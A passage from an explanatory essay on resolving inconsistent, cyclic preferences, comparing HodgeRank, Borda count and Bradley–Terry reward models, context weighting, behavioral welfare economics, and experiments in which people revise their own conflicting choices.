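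Jiang and colleagues treat a small remainder as a certificate that the ranking is reliable. If the remainder is large, they see no reason to think the scores more informative than the cycle. They also distrust the order of any pair whose cyclic part is larger than its difference in scores. The cyclic part is 7 times the difference in scores for A and B, 1.75 times for B and C, and 1.4 times for C and A. By their test, the order of every pair in the ranking C, B, A is untrustworthy.

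The ranking also differs from the minimal repair, which is C, A, B. A's 9–1 loss to C lowers A's score and B's 6–4 win over C raises B's, enough to put B above A despite A's 7–3 win over B.

Jiang and colleagues show that minimizing HodgeRank's squared error over individual choices, with only +1 and −1 allowed as fitted strengths, gives the ranking that contradicts the fewest choices. HodgeRank instead lets the gaps between options take any size, which makes it much easier to compute because it only has to solve a system of linear equations.

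### Adding up wins

When every pair is compared equally often, HodgeRank produces the same order as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. The Borda count gives an option one point each time a voter ranks another option below it, so an option's total is the number of pairwise comparisons it wins. Among the flats, C won 13 comparisons, B won 9 and A won 8.

This ranking can differ from the one that contradicts the fewest choices, but Jiang and colleagues cite a theorem by Saari and Merlin that limits how. Whichever options one rule ranks first and last, the other rule must rank in the same relative order, and this is the only constraint. With three options, the two rankings can therefore differ only by a swap of two neighbours, as they do for the flats, but with many options they can differ much more.

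The Bradley–Terry model, the standard way to train a reward model from human comparisons, also ranks by total wins when the data are balanced. A reward model is a program that gives each possible response of an AI system a score. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a person chooses i over j with probability

> σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

and r is the score. Training picks the scores that make the observed choices most probable. At the best fit, the number of wins the model predicts for each option equals the number it actually had. If every pair comes up equally often, each option's predicted wins, counting half a win against itself, are the same increasing function of its score. More wins therefore mean a higher score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* gives a proof and traces the underlying equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

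For the flats, the fitted scores are about 0.41 for C, −0.14 for B and −0.28 for A. The model predicts that the person will choose B over A 53% of the time, but they did so only 30% of the time. It also predicts that they will choose C over B 63% of the time, but they did so only 40% of the time. Further training on the same record would not correct these predictions, because they are already the best the model can make.

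A small gap in scores can matter a lot once a system optimises for them. In the usual formula for fine-tuning, training multiplies a response's probability by a factor proportional to exp(βr), where r is the response's reward and β sets how strongly reward affects the probability. With β at 10, the gap of 0.14 would multiply the odds of recommending B instead of A by about four.

This kind of reversal can happen without a cycle. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example in which A beats both B and C about 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. The majority preference in each pair matches the ranking A, B, C, so a minimal repair would change nothing. But B wins 64% of its comparisons on average and A wins 60%, and the Bradley–Terry model puts B first.

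One can defend this, because the Borda count rewards options that do well against all the others, and a person might reasonably want an assistant to pick such an option. But the ranking depends on which options are on the list. Suppose the list includes a second flat, practically identical to B, with the same results against A and C and a 5–5 split against B. A now has 15 wins and each copy of B has 14, so A moves above B. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* discusses this sensitivity to near-duplicates as a particular problem for language models, which can produce many paraphrases of the same answer.

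### Changing the assumptions

HodgeRank gives a unique answer, but that answer depends on how it measures error and strength of preference, and on how often the person faced each pair. In each row of this table, one of these changes while the person's tendencies stay the same.

| Change | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.13 | −0.07 | 0.20 | C, B, A |
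| Absolute error instead of squared | many solutions | many solutions | many solutions | any of the six |
| Strength as log odds | −0.45 | −0.15 | 0.60 | C, B, A |
| Every majority has strength 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | three-way tie |
| A 6–4 majority has strength 0.5, larger ones 1 | 0 | −0.17 | 0.17 | C, A, B |
| A against B asked 30 times, split 21–9 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.20 | C, A, B |
| B against C asked 40 times, split 24–16 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.04 | B, C, A |
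| C against A never asked | 0.33 | −0.07 | −0.27 | A, B, C |

Jiang and colleagues discuss absolute error as an alternative that is less sensitive to outliers, but it doesn't determine the flats' scores or even their ranking. Any scores have to remove a total of 1.4 from the strengths around the loop, and absolute error is the same however that total is divided among the pairs. Giving all three flats the same score has a total error of 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.4, which is the minimum, and each of the six rankings has scores that also achieve it. Squared error spreads the 1.4 evenly because it penalizes one large error more than several small ones with the same total. The even split is convenient, but it isn't evidence that the person's preferences are wrong by the same amount in all three pairs.

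The scale is just as open. Jiang and colleagues list four ways to measure strength: differences between ratings, ratios of ratings, margins, and log odds (the logarithm of wins divided by losses). Log odds rank the flats in the same order as margins but space them differently. B is 20% of the way from A to C on the margin scale and 29% on the log-odds scale. If these scores were utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, the person would be indifferent between B for certain and a gamble between C and A, with the chance of C being 20% on the margin scale and 29% on the log-odds scale. The thirty choices involved no gambles, so they can't show whether either figure is right.

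A coarser scale can also change the order. If we count a 6–4 split as a slight preference and any wider split as a full one, the ranking becomes C, A, B. This scale is reasonable because a 6–4 split is weak evidence of a preference.

The same thing happens with real ratings. Jiang and colleagues ranked six films from Netflix data using three scales, and each scale put the top three films, *Shakespeare in Love*, *Witness* and *October Sky*, in a different order. *Witness* was second using differences between ratings, first using ratios and third using margins. The order of the bottom three stayed the same. The pairwise test was useful here because it flagged the order of *Witness* and *October Sky* as unreliable. These ratings came from many viewers, so they don't show how much the scale matters for one person.

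A deeper problem is that how often someone chooses an option doesn't always show how strongly they prefer it. Xing points out that an even split can mean that two options are about equally good, or that one is much better in a way that is hard to notice. In Xing's model, the log odds of a choice are the true difference in value multiplied by the attention the person gives to that pair, plus a default tendency such as a habit of choosing the first option. If the defaults can vary freely from pair to pair, any set of true values would fit the data. Attention alone can't explain the choices between the flats, because it can weaken a preference but not reverse it, and no true values agree with all three majorities.

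Other measurements, such as response times, might help. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, a task with a known correct answer. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference, but response times carried some, because people answered faster when the difference was large. The same may not hold for choices between flats, where no experimenter knows the true difference.

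The number of questions matters because least squares divides the 1.4 error among the pairs in inverse proportion to how often the person compared each one. If the person compares A with B three times as often as each other pair, that pair absorbs only 0.2 of the error, and A moves above B. Total wins would then no longer give the right order, because C would have the fewest wins but also the fewest comparisons.

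Changing how often each pair is compared can produce any of the six rankings. Suppose the person compared A with B 100 times, B with C 300 times and C with A 30 times, choosing in the same proportions as before. The scores would be 0.1 for A, 0 for B and −0.1 for C, so A would rank first even though the person chose C over A in 27 of 30 comparisons. If the person had never compared C with A, the scores would fit perfectly and the certificate of reliability would be flawless, because the remaining comparisons would not form a loop.

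*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that the Bradley–Terry model has the same dependence. When no scores fit, training finds the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the observed ones in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. Each pair is weighted by how often it appears in the data. Xing shows that when preferences are weak, this is approximately the same as applying HodgeRank to log odds.

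### How it compares with minimal repair on random preferences

*Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* tested HodgeRank on the same kinds of graph as its minimal repairs, giving every arrow a strength of 1. HodgeRank always returns a single ranking in polynomial time, though it may contain ties. It scores all the options equally when the graph has no arrows or consists only of a three-cycle.

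HodgeRank is somewhat worse than minimal repair at keeping the parts of a person's preferences that were already consistent. With five options, it preserved 93% of them on average, compared with 97% for minimal repair. With seven options, the figures were 83% and 93%, and with ten options HodgeRank preserved 70%. These figures slightly overstate HodgeRank's performance, because a tie counts as preserving a preference in either direction.

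HodgeRank doesn't help with the Allais pair. If the four gambles are treated as separate options, the person has compared them in two unconnected pairs, so scores can fit both choices perfectly. But those scores can't be expected utilities. The essay reports finding no general way to resolve such conflicts.

### Reward models and cycles from many people

Most work on cycles in reward modelling concerns data pooled from several people, each of whom may be consistent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long et al., 2025) proves that a reward model can match the majority preference on every pair if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. It also shows that, with at least three people whose rankings are random in a certain sense, the probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.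 Real people's rankings are much less random, so this result doesn't establish how common cycles are in practice.

Training may not find a matching reward model even if one exists, as Xing's example without a cycle shows. An exact Bradley–Terry fit requires the log odds to add up to zero around every loop, which is a stronger condition than having no majority cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) likewise argues that no scalar reward fits pooled preferences whose strengths don't cancel out around a loop, even if the model has perfect information about each response.

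Xing measured the size of this problem in 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the squared strength, compared with about 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone. The excess was statistically significant, though it weakened when ties counted as half a win for each side. Using a single score for each model lost only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison. So the cycles seem real but small, and their share is far below the 78% in the example of the flats.

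Developers often treat cycles as mistakes. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) looks for a small set of an AI judge's comparisons to delete so that the rest contain no cycle, then computes rewards. The pipeline in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) corrects labels or gives them less weight if they create cycles that contradict a trusted reward model. It then uses Bradley–Terry as a smooth approximation to the partly cyclic data. Both methods change the preference data before fitting scores, and the second also depends on the trusted model's ranking.

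*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the cycle, using a reward model with one part that scores each response and another that can represent cyclic preferences, much like the split in HodgeRank. The model improved accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 by 1.23% when built on the small language model Gemma-2B-it. The gain is modest, and the paper emphasises performance on questions involving ties, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from representing cycles. A model like this can predict cyclic choices but no longer ranks the options, so a system that uses it needs some other rule for acting, such as choosing at random among the options in a cycle.

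### Cycles from a single chooser

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) distinguishes disagreements between annotators from cycles that arise when different features decide different comparisons. Such cycles can occur within one person's choices, as with the coffee drinker. Pairwise comparisons alone can't identify which hidden types of annotator produced the data, and a reward model trained only on the pooled choices can't distinguish these cycles from disagreements between annotators.

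What the scores mean depends on whether the choices came from one person or several. If the thirty choices between flats came from several people with different tastes, the ranking C, B, A would be a compromise between them, and we could ask whether it was fair. If they came from one person, the scores would estimate what that person wants, and ranking B above A would conflict with the person's own direct choices.

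There is less evidence about cycles within one chooser, and some of it concerns language models. Pooling a language model's answers can produce cycles even if each answer comes from one of several coherent rankings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) examined repeated forced choices and found that a statistical model with several rankings predicted them better than a single ranking did. It could also recover the separate rankings from the pooled answers. The flats example has the same structure, with one ranking for each mood. HodgeRank and Bradley–Terry both rank the flats C, B, A from the pooled choices, which matches neither mood's ranking.

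## Repairs that give some contexts more weight

The flats' cycle appears only when the calm and hurried choices are pooled, so a different kind of repair treats the mixing of contexts as the source of the inconsistency. It restores coherence by discarding one context or giving it less weight. It is hard to decide which context to discount, because the choices alone don't determine this.

### How much the weight matters

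Suppose calm choices get a weight of w, between 0 and 1, and hurried choices get 1 − w. The weighted share of choices that favour the first flat in each pair is then:

> A over B: w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4 + 0.6w
>
> B over C: 0.2w + (1 − w) = 1 − 0.8w
>
> C over A: 0.8w + (1 − w) = 1 − 0.2w

An option wins a pair if its share is above one half. C beats A at every weight, A beats B when w is above 1/6, and B beats C when w is below 5/8. So the majorities give the order B, C, A when w is below 1/6 and C, A, B when w is above 5/8. When w is between 1/6 and 5/8, they form a cycle.

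Weighting one mood slightly more than the other doesn't remove the cycle, which remains for nearly half of the possible weights. The cycle disappears only if a calm choice counts more than 5/3 as much as a hurried one, or a hurried choice counts more than five times as much as a calm one.

Inside that range, a ranking still requires another method. The minimal repair reverses the result with the smallest weighted margin. The margin is 1.2w − 0.2 for A over B and 1 − 1.6w for B over C, and the two are equal when w is 3/7. The Borda count adds up each flat's shares, giving 0.4 + 0.8w for A, 1.6 − 1.4w for B and 1 + 0.6w for C.

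| Weight w on calm choices | Pairwise majorities | Minimal repair | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/6 | B, C, A | B, C, A | B, C, A |
| 1/6 to 0.3 | cycle | B, C, A | B, C, A |
| 0.3 to 3/7 | cycle | B, C, A | C, B, A |
| 3/7 to 6/11 | cycle | C, A, B | C, B, A |
| 6/11 to 5/8 | cycle | C, A, B | C, A, B |
| 5/8 to 1 | C, A, B | C, A, B | C, A, B |

Ordinary pooling is the case where w is 1/2. Flat A never comes first, because C beats it in both moods. Whether B or C comes first depends on w, and a moderate weighting is enough to change the winner: if a hurried choice counts just over 4/3 as much as a calm one, the minimal repair puts B first.

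The thresholds also depend on very few choices. If the person had split 3–2 between C and B when calm, instead of 4–1, the cycle would last until w reached 5/6 and the minimal repair would switch at w = 1/2.

A single weight assumes that mood matters equally for every pair, which might not be true. A and B might differ mainly in the small print of the lease, which takes a calm reader, while B and C might differ mostly in how the street feels, which a quick reaction captures well. Using the calm answer for A and B and the hurried answer for B and C gives A over B and B over C. The person prefers C to A in both moods, so the preferences form a cycle again. So choosing the more trustworthy context for each comparison doesn't guarantee a coherent ranking.

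### Deciding which choices count as mistakes

Economists have the same problem when they use inconsistent choices to judge whether a policy makes people better off. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2009) describes an approach by Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel that defines welfare directly in terms of choice, without trying to recover hidden objectives. In Bernheim's later version, the analyst identifies the choices that merit deference and builds a standard of welfare from them. The standard ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available, so the analyst can keep some choices that conflict with each other.

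One rule for selecting choices is to leave out the mistakes. Economists often apply this rule circularly, defining a mistake as a choice that goes against the person's true preferences and then inferring those preferences from the choices that weren't mistakes.

Bernheim avoids the problem by defining mistakes without mentioning preferences. A choice is a mistake if the person misunderstood the options, given the information they had, and would have chosen differently without the misunderstanding. In his example, a woman has looked into a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears, but later misremembers the pears as bananas and takes the yellow box. She may also like pears better than apples, so her choice is a mistake only if she would take the red box after looking again. Regret wouldn't prove a mistake, because she might have changed her mind. But if she says that she forgot about the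 pears and would otherwise have taken the apples, we know what she misunderstood.

Applying this definition requires evidence about what people believed. Bernheim compares two investments. One grows $10 at 6% a day, compounded for 15 days, and the other pays $24 after 15 days. They are worth almost the same, so someone who would pay more for one than for the other is inconsistent, but the two prices don't show which is wrong. If the person also fails a test on compound interest, that is a reason to discard their price for the compounding investment and keep the other.

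Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi used this design to evaluate financial education. Their main lesson greatly improved people's understanding of compound interest and moved their valuations in the right direction, but it didn't improve their choices overall. People changed their valuations in response to the motivational parts of the lesson, not its substance. So choices made after teaching don't necessarily deserve more weight than choices made before it.

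Bernheim sets a high standard of proof for calling a choice a mistake. Chetty, Looney and Kroft found that shoppers buy less when price tags include sales tax, and treated the purchases made under ordinary tags as mistakes. Yet their survey showed that shoppers knew about the tax. Bernheim objects that the two kinds of tag might make shoppers think about different things, such as how much of the money goes to the government. Two conflicting choices imply a mistake only if the person has a single, stable preference, and that assumption is in doubt here.

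The same test could rule out some of the hurried choices between flats. The person may have rushed and thought that B was ten minutes from work when it is forty, and would choose C after a reminder. But if they knew all the facts and still chose B in a hurry, Bernheim's definition gives no reason to discard that choice, so the choices made in both moods stay in the record.

### Calm, experience and active choice

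Many economists are willing to discard more than this. *Which choices merit deference?* (Ferreira, 2022) describes a common view that only choices made after rational deliberation are a reliable guide to a person's welfare. An influential version divides thinking into a fast, automatic mode and a slow, controlled one, and counts only choices made in the slow mode. For the flats, this would mean setting w to 1, which puts C first.

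The case for giving some contexts more weight is strongest in addiction. Bernheim and Rangel pointed to research showing that addictive drugs disrupt the brain mechanism that learns which cues predict rewards, so choices made around drug cues are based on a faulty forecast of reward. Bernheim warns against extending this argument to every impulsive choice, since the evidence concerns one specific malfunction.

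In other cases, the evidence is much less direct. Ferreira notes that observers can rarely tell how carefully someone thought about a particular choice, so they rely on studies of other people, such as eye-tracking experiments. Requiring deliberation also seems too demanding, because people make many good choices out of habit.

It is also unclear whether calm is the normal state and other states are distortions. *Constructive Alignment* reviews evidence that hunger and arousal change how patient people are and how they evaluate risk, and that scarcity makes urgent needs weigh more heavily. But it also cites accounts on which some such shifts are sensible adaptations to limited attention and memory. For example, a rushed person who ignores half the details may be using the available time well.

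*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) raises a more general objection. Behavioural economists often imagine a perfectly rational agent inside each person, whose preferences are hidden by psychological errors. But a choice can vary with context without any error of reasoning. Someone who takes whichever dessert is at the front of the counter may like them all about equally and be happy to choose by position. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) defends the appeal to informed preferences against this objection. One can accept the dessert example and still want to correct some context effects, such as a diner's failure to notice the fruit at the back. But that requires knowing why the context made a difference, which can't be learned from a list of choices alone.

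Experience is a more concrete reason to give some choices extra weight. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) cites evidence that new credit-card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones. Paying a fee cuts a person's chance of paying it again the next month by a third. Newcomers are unlikely to be paying late fees because they enjoy it. Their later choices seem a better guide to what they want because they have felt the consequences of the earlier ones.

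This argument depends on a fairly stable environment and clear feedback. Choosing a flat offers little of either, since people move rarely and never find out what living in the other flats would have been like. Saving for retirement offers even less, because people see the consequences only when it is too late to practise.

Beshears and colleagues also give less weight to passive choices. At four companies where new employees had to sign up for a retirement plan, between 25% and 43% had joined within six months of being hired. When the companies enrolled people automatically and let them opt out, between 86% and 96% were in the plan. Inertia explains much of the difference, so neither figure shows how many employees wanted to save. When a company instead required an explicit decision, enrolment was between the opt-in and opt-out rates, slightly closer to the opt-out rate. Requiring a decision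 helps with defaults, but not with the thirty choices between flats, which were all active already.

These grounds can conflict. An experienced renter may choose quickly, while a first-time renter may deliberate for a week over the wrong features. Beshears and colleagues treat their various measures of people's real interests as complementary, and recommend that governments give advice only when the measures mostly agree. That is a sensible policy for governments, but it doesn't determine how much weight to give calm relative to experience.

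### The values behind the selection

Guilhem Lecouteux and Ivan Mitrouchev argue that economists who infer welfare from inconsistent choices rely on values that they often leave unstated. They define a context as a combination of features that influence a choice but that the analyst considers irrelevant to the person's welfare. An analyst who treats hurry as a context has therefore already judged it irrelevant to welfare. Someone choosing a flat might disagree and think its appeal on a hectic morning matters a great deal, since most mornings there will be hectic.

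They distinguish three values. The last column of the table applies them to the flats, treating the majority in each mood as the person's choice.

| Value | Requirement | Result for the flats |
|---|---|---|
| Normative individualism | An option chosen in every context is better, and an option never chosen is not better | C is better than A; the other pairs stay open |
| Normative context-independence | What is better for the person doesn't vary with context | One ranking, but no indication of which |
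| Consumer sovereignty | In each context, what the person chooses is better for them | C, A, B when calm and B, C, A when hurried |

If people chose the same way in every context, normative individualism would imply both context-independence and sovereignty. When their choices vary between contexts, these two values conflict, and economists have to choose between them. A repair that returns a single ranking keeps context-independence, so it must overrule the person's choices in at least one context.

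Normative individualism narrows the rankings of the flats to the three that put C above A: B, C, A; C, B, A; and C, A, B. These are the same three that appeared as w, the weight on calm choices, went from 0 to 1, so normative individualism can't help with the choice of w.

Robert Sugden avoids the choice by keeping sovereignty and giving up on measuring welfare. He would judge institutions by the opportunities they give people to get whatever they want at the time. *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) replies to Sugden's criticisms and argues that his alternative also has limitations. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev worry that Sugden's approach doesn't allow for people making mistakes, even when they regard their own addiction as a failure of self-control or a seller has manipulated them.

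They propose a weaker value, consumer autonomy, under which a choice has automatic authority only if the person knows which contextual features are influencing it. If the hurried person doesn't realise that haste makes them overlook the commute, their choice loses that authority. Awareness isn't sufficient, because a smoker may know about the craving and still wish it had no influence. Consumer autonomy seems a reasonable protection against manipulation, but someone who knows exactly how hurry affects them, and doesn't mind, can still rank the flats differently in the two moods.

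### Choices that the person later confirms

Ferreira would let the person decide which of their choices count. A choice is confirmed if, when their welfare is evaluated, the person would want themselves to make it again in the same circumstances. What they would want can differ from what they would do, since a smoker can expect to smoke another cigarette and still want to refuse it.

In Ferreira's main example, Norah chooses an apple for next week's snack but takes a Snickers bar when the day arrives. Bernheim and Rangel's standard can't rank the two snacks if none of her choices are discarded. The view that gives more weight to deliberate choices ranks the apple higher. Suppose a week later Norah says she would want the Snickers in both situations. On Ferreira's account, the Snickers is then better for her by her own judgment.

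Three arguments support this. One is that people often don't want their past preferences satisfied, even carefully considered ones. Norah might buy standard travel insurance after long thought and later wish she had bought the premium policy. Or she might have ordered pork chops for years before she came to object to animal suffering. It would be strange to count those old orders against the vegetarian roast.

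Confirmation also seems to reflect parts of well-being that choices can leave out. When researchers asked a large sample of Americans to trade off more than a hundred aspects of well-being, being a good person who lives by their own values ranked fourth among the personal aspects. Ferreira's remaining argument is about sovereignty. On this view, respecting people's sovereignty means respecting the choices they want others to respect.

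Economists commonly object to relying on such statements because people can make them without having to act on them. At one company that Beshears and colleagues discuss, two-thirds of survey respondents said they were saving too little. A third of those planned to save more within two months, but almost none did. One can read this as proof that either the statements or the behaviour is a poor guide to people's preferences. Ferreira accepts that people may answer dishonestly or strategically, or respond to the wording of the question. The suggested remedies include giving people information, asking them to swear to tell the truth, presenting the question in several ways and pointing out answers that form a cycle.

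These remedies would probably help, but they bring back some of the original problem, because somebody has to decide which conditions are good for confirming a choice. If the person choosing between flats confirms the calm choices on a quiet Sunday and the hurried ones on a Monday morning, we have to decide which day's confirmation to trust.

Even a sincere answer may not hold at other times. Norah loved last week's theatre matinee, but today she is hungover and wouldn't want to go again. Her answer is a bad guide for next Wednesday, even though it is a good one for today. Ferreira acknowledges this limit and suggests asking about the period the decision will affect.

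Confirmation may also leave conflicts in place. A person who likes variety could endorse the apple on one day and the Snickers on another. A smoker who wants to quit confirms none of their cigarettes, and Ferreira's method then does not determine whether smoking or not smoking is better for them. The method could give a single ranking of the flats only if the person confirmed a coherent set of choices, and it does not ensure that they will.

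### Earlier and later choices

The time of choice is also a context. A hyperbolic discounter plans to wait for a larger reward but takes a smaller one once it is available immediately. Many economists regard the patient choice as the real preference and the impatient one as a bias. Beshears and colleagues observe that we can't tell from the choices which preference is real without a further normative assumption. Bernheim is wary of favoring the patient choice, because people at the end of their lives tend to regret working too much, and the economists who recommend patience for everyone may just be successful workaholics.

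People also change their minds and give careless answers. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied both possibilities in *Moral Change or Noise?* by repeatedly asking people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each question described the patients by eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and expected years of life gained. Participants completed up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each, over as much as two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. The analysis covers the 404 people who gave valid responses in at least three sessions.

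When a comparison was repeated, people changed their answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features were more evenly split. This suggests that much of the instability came from choices between closely matched patients.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session and measured how well the models' predictions agreed. Agreement fell only weakly as the time between sessions grew (correlation −0.12), though for some people the change was much larger. The study split participants at the median on both measures, which put 147 people in the group with stable answers and models and 153 in the group where both were unstable. A median split puts about half of the people on each side regardless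 of the data, so these counts don't measure how common serious instability is.

The instability made people harder to predict. For models trained on one person's answers, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher on average in the doubly unstable group than in the doubly stable one. For a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on pooled answers, the gap was 5 points, though that model did worse for everyone.

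Some of the gap is unavoidable, because no model can predict random choices. Better evidence of real change comes from the doubly unstable group, where errors usually grew as more time passed after a model was trained. This growth was clear for models trained on three of the four sessions tested and fell just short of statistical significance for the fourth.

The right weights for a person's answers depend on whether a change in those answers is noise or a change of mind. Suppose somebody chooses patient X in the first three sessions and patient Y in the last two. If they changed their mind after the third session, only the last two answers should count, so the system should choose Y. If their answers vary at random around a fixed preference, all five should count equally, and the 3–2 majority weakly favours X.

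Mistaking random errors for a change of mind, or the reverse, can lead to the wrong preference. If a person has a fixed preference but answers wrongly 20% of the time, relying on the latest answer gives that same error rate, while taking the majority of five answers lowers it to about 6%. But if the person has really changed their mind, the majority may still reflect a view they have given up. Keswani and colleagues therefore suggest reweighting the data for real changes of mind and using methods that withstand random errors for noise.

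It is hard to tell which answers deserve more weight, because the same pattern of choices can support opposite weightings. The participants with stable answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, in which case their earlier answers deserve more weight, or they may have been working out what they cared about most, in which case the later ones do.

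The same problem could arise with the flats if the person had made all the calm choices a year before the hurried ones. A real change of mind during that year would be a reason to set w near 0, which puts B first. If the two sets of answers differed only by chance, w should be 1/2, and both the minimal repair and the Borda count would put C first. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show why someone's preferences changed, and that researchers should also ask people for their reasons.

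## Asking people to reconsider their own inconsistent choices

Most of the repairs described so far start from a finished record of choices. An alternative is to show people their own conflicting choices and let them revise them. Economists and psychologists have run experiments like this since the 1960s, mostly to find out whether people who break the axioms of expected utility theory think they have made a mistake. The results also matter for choosing a repair, because if people reliably settled their own conflicts, and did so the same way each time, nobody else would have to choose a repair for them.

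### Savage's correction and the first experiments

In 1952 Maurice Allais gave the statistician Leonard Savage a pair of choices like the one with the certain million and the two long shots. Savage, whose 1954 book gave expected utility theory one of its standard foundations, answered as most people do, which violated his own theory. After thinking it over, he still chose the certain prize but switched to the long shot with the slightly better chance of the smaller prize. He wrote that in doing so he had "corrected an error".

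Savage saw from the independence axiom that his two answers conflicted, but the axiom didn't determine which one to change. To decide, he asked himself whether he would give up the smaller prize for ten chances in eleven of winning the larger one, and found that he wouldn't. Someone who would make that trade could accept all of Savage's reasoning and change the other answer, giving up the certain million.

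In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would follow Savage. Participants answered an Allais problem, read an argument for the opposite answer, and then chose again. Most violated the theory, and few changed their choices. In a second experiment, participants read both arguments before choosing. They found the case against independence more convincing, but most of them chose in line with independence in the Allais problem. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) reviews these and other early experiments.

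Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* that Slovic and Tversky had only 29 participants, who made hypothetical choices. Humphrey and Kruse have since repeated the test with more people and real money, and again many people kept choices that broke the axiom. Each participant read an argument against their own earlier choices, so those who had followed the axiom read a case for breaking it. Some people switched in each direction, and about as many broke the axiom afterwards as before.

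Some early results were more favorable to the axioms. Kenneth MacCrimmon spent about half an hour discussing the principles of decision theory with business executives, and most of their choices fit the principles either at the start or after the discussion. Later researchers worried that the discussion had pushed the executives towards agreeing. In 1969 Tversky found that students often chose in cycles but accepted transitivity when he pointed the cycles out.

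In all these experiments, a participant who leaves a conflict unresolved may have rejected the axiom or may not have understood it. But the harder an experimenter works to explain the axiom, the more pressure participants may feel to agree with it.

### Showing people the conflict without naming a rule

Benjamin and colleagues tried to get around this by never stating an axiom. They gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices between ways of investing for retirement, all drawn from one decision tree. In the tree, a person picks a safe or a risky investment at 35 and, after taking the risk, chooses again at 50. The students faced the same options in seven formats. One format showed a plan as a 50% chance followed by another 50% chance, and another showed it as a single 25% chance. Under expected utility theory, the format shouldn't matter. The formats split the independence axiom into small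 steps, so students could easily see why someone might want to give the same answer in two formats.

Next, a computer program showed each student pairs of their own conflicting answers and asked whether it made sense to choose differently in the two situations. Students who thought the answers should match could pick which one to keep. The program also showed them pairs that already matched, to check whether people change their answers just because they are asked about them. When a student's choices formed a cycle, the program listed all the options in it, and the student could rank them or tick a box refusing to.

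Of the 596 students, 237 came back two to four weeks later and went through everything again. They made 46.0% of their conflicting pairs consistent, but changed only 1.9% of the pairs that were already consistent. They ranked the options in 73% of the cycles they saw. Over the two sessions, cycles fell from 38.1% to 5.3% of those possible, and other conflicts from 22.4% to 8.4%.

Much of the improvement wore off between sessions. Students averaged 1.1 cycles at the start of the first session and 0.1 at the end. When they returned, they averaged 0.8 at the start and 0.2 at the end. Most faced different amounts of money the second time, so they were making new cycles and not just repeating old answers. They had learned a little about choosing consistently, but most of the coherence came from reconsidering their choices.

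One kind of conflict didn't become rarer. Suppose a student turns down the safe investment at 35 and then chooses between two more investments at 50. One of the axioms requires the same choice at 50 as the student would make if the safe investment had never been on offer. Students broke this axiom in 13.9% of the possible cases at the start and in 14.2% at the end. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that regret may be the reason, as it may be for the Allais pair. But a simple model of how the rejected option might affect the later choice predicted that students would take more risk after rejecting it, and their revised choices showed no such pattern.

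The students' explanations don't all fit the idea that they were correcting mistakes. After settling a conflict, 46% said they had made a mistake the first time, but 38% said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. For the 38%, the new answer may be a perfectly good preference, but it isn't the one they started with. Students who refused to rank the options in a cycle most often said they didn't know what they preferred (46%). Another 20% said they felt like a game show winner described in the survey, who prefers the first prize to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

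Benjamin and colleagues also acknowledge that their wording may have hinted at the expected answer. The program told students they had chosen one option in one question "but" the other option in another. The matching pairs can't rule out this influence, because the screens for those pairs didn't use the word "but".

### Asking people which rules they want to follow

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) presented each of six axioms to 110 people, mostly students, as a rule that could make a choice on their behalf. Under the transitivity rule, somebody who chose A over B and B over C would automatically get A instead of C. Participants could accept the rule or decide for themselves, and their decision could affect how much money they received. About 85% accepted each axiom. To check that people weren't just accepting whatever they saw, the study also offered the reverse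 of each axiom, such as a rule that would pick C over A. Only about 10% accepted these.

The same people then chose between gambles similar to ones that had produced violations in earlier research. Accepting an axiom didn't help people follow it. They broke accepted axioms 30% of the time and declined axioms 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. When participants broke an axiom they had accepted, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them the axiom next to their choices. They could then change their choices, drop the axiom, do both, or do neither.

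| Axiom | What it requires | Violations | Changed gambles | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | the same answer when a question comes up twice | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | a choice between two gambles that doesn't depend on whether a third is on offer | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | no cycles | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
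| Branch independence | a choice that stays the same when another shared part replaces one that both gambles have | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
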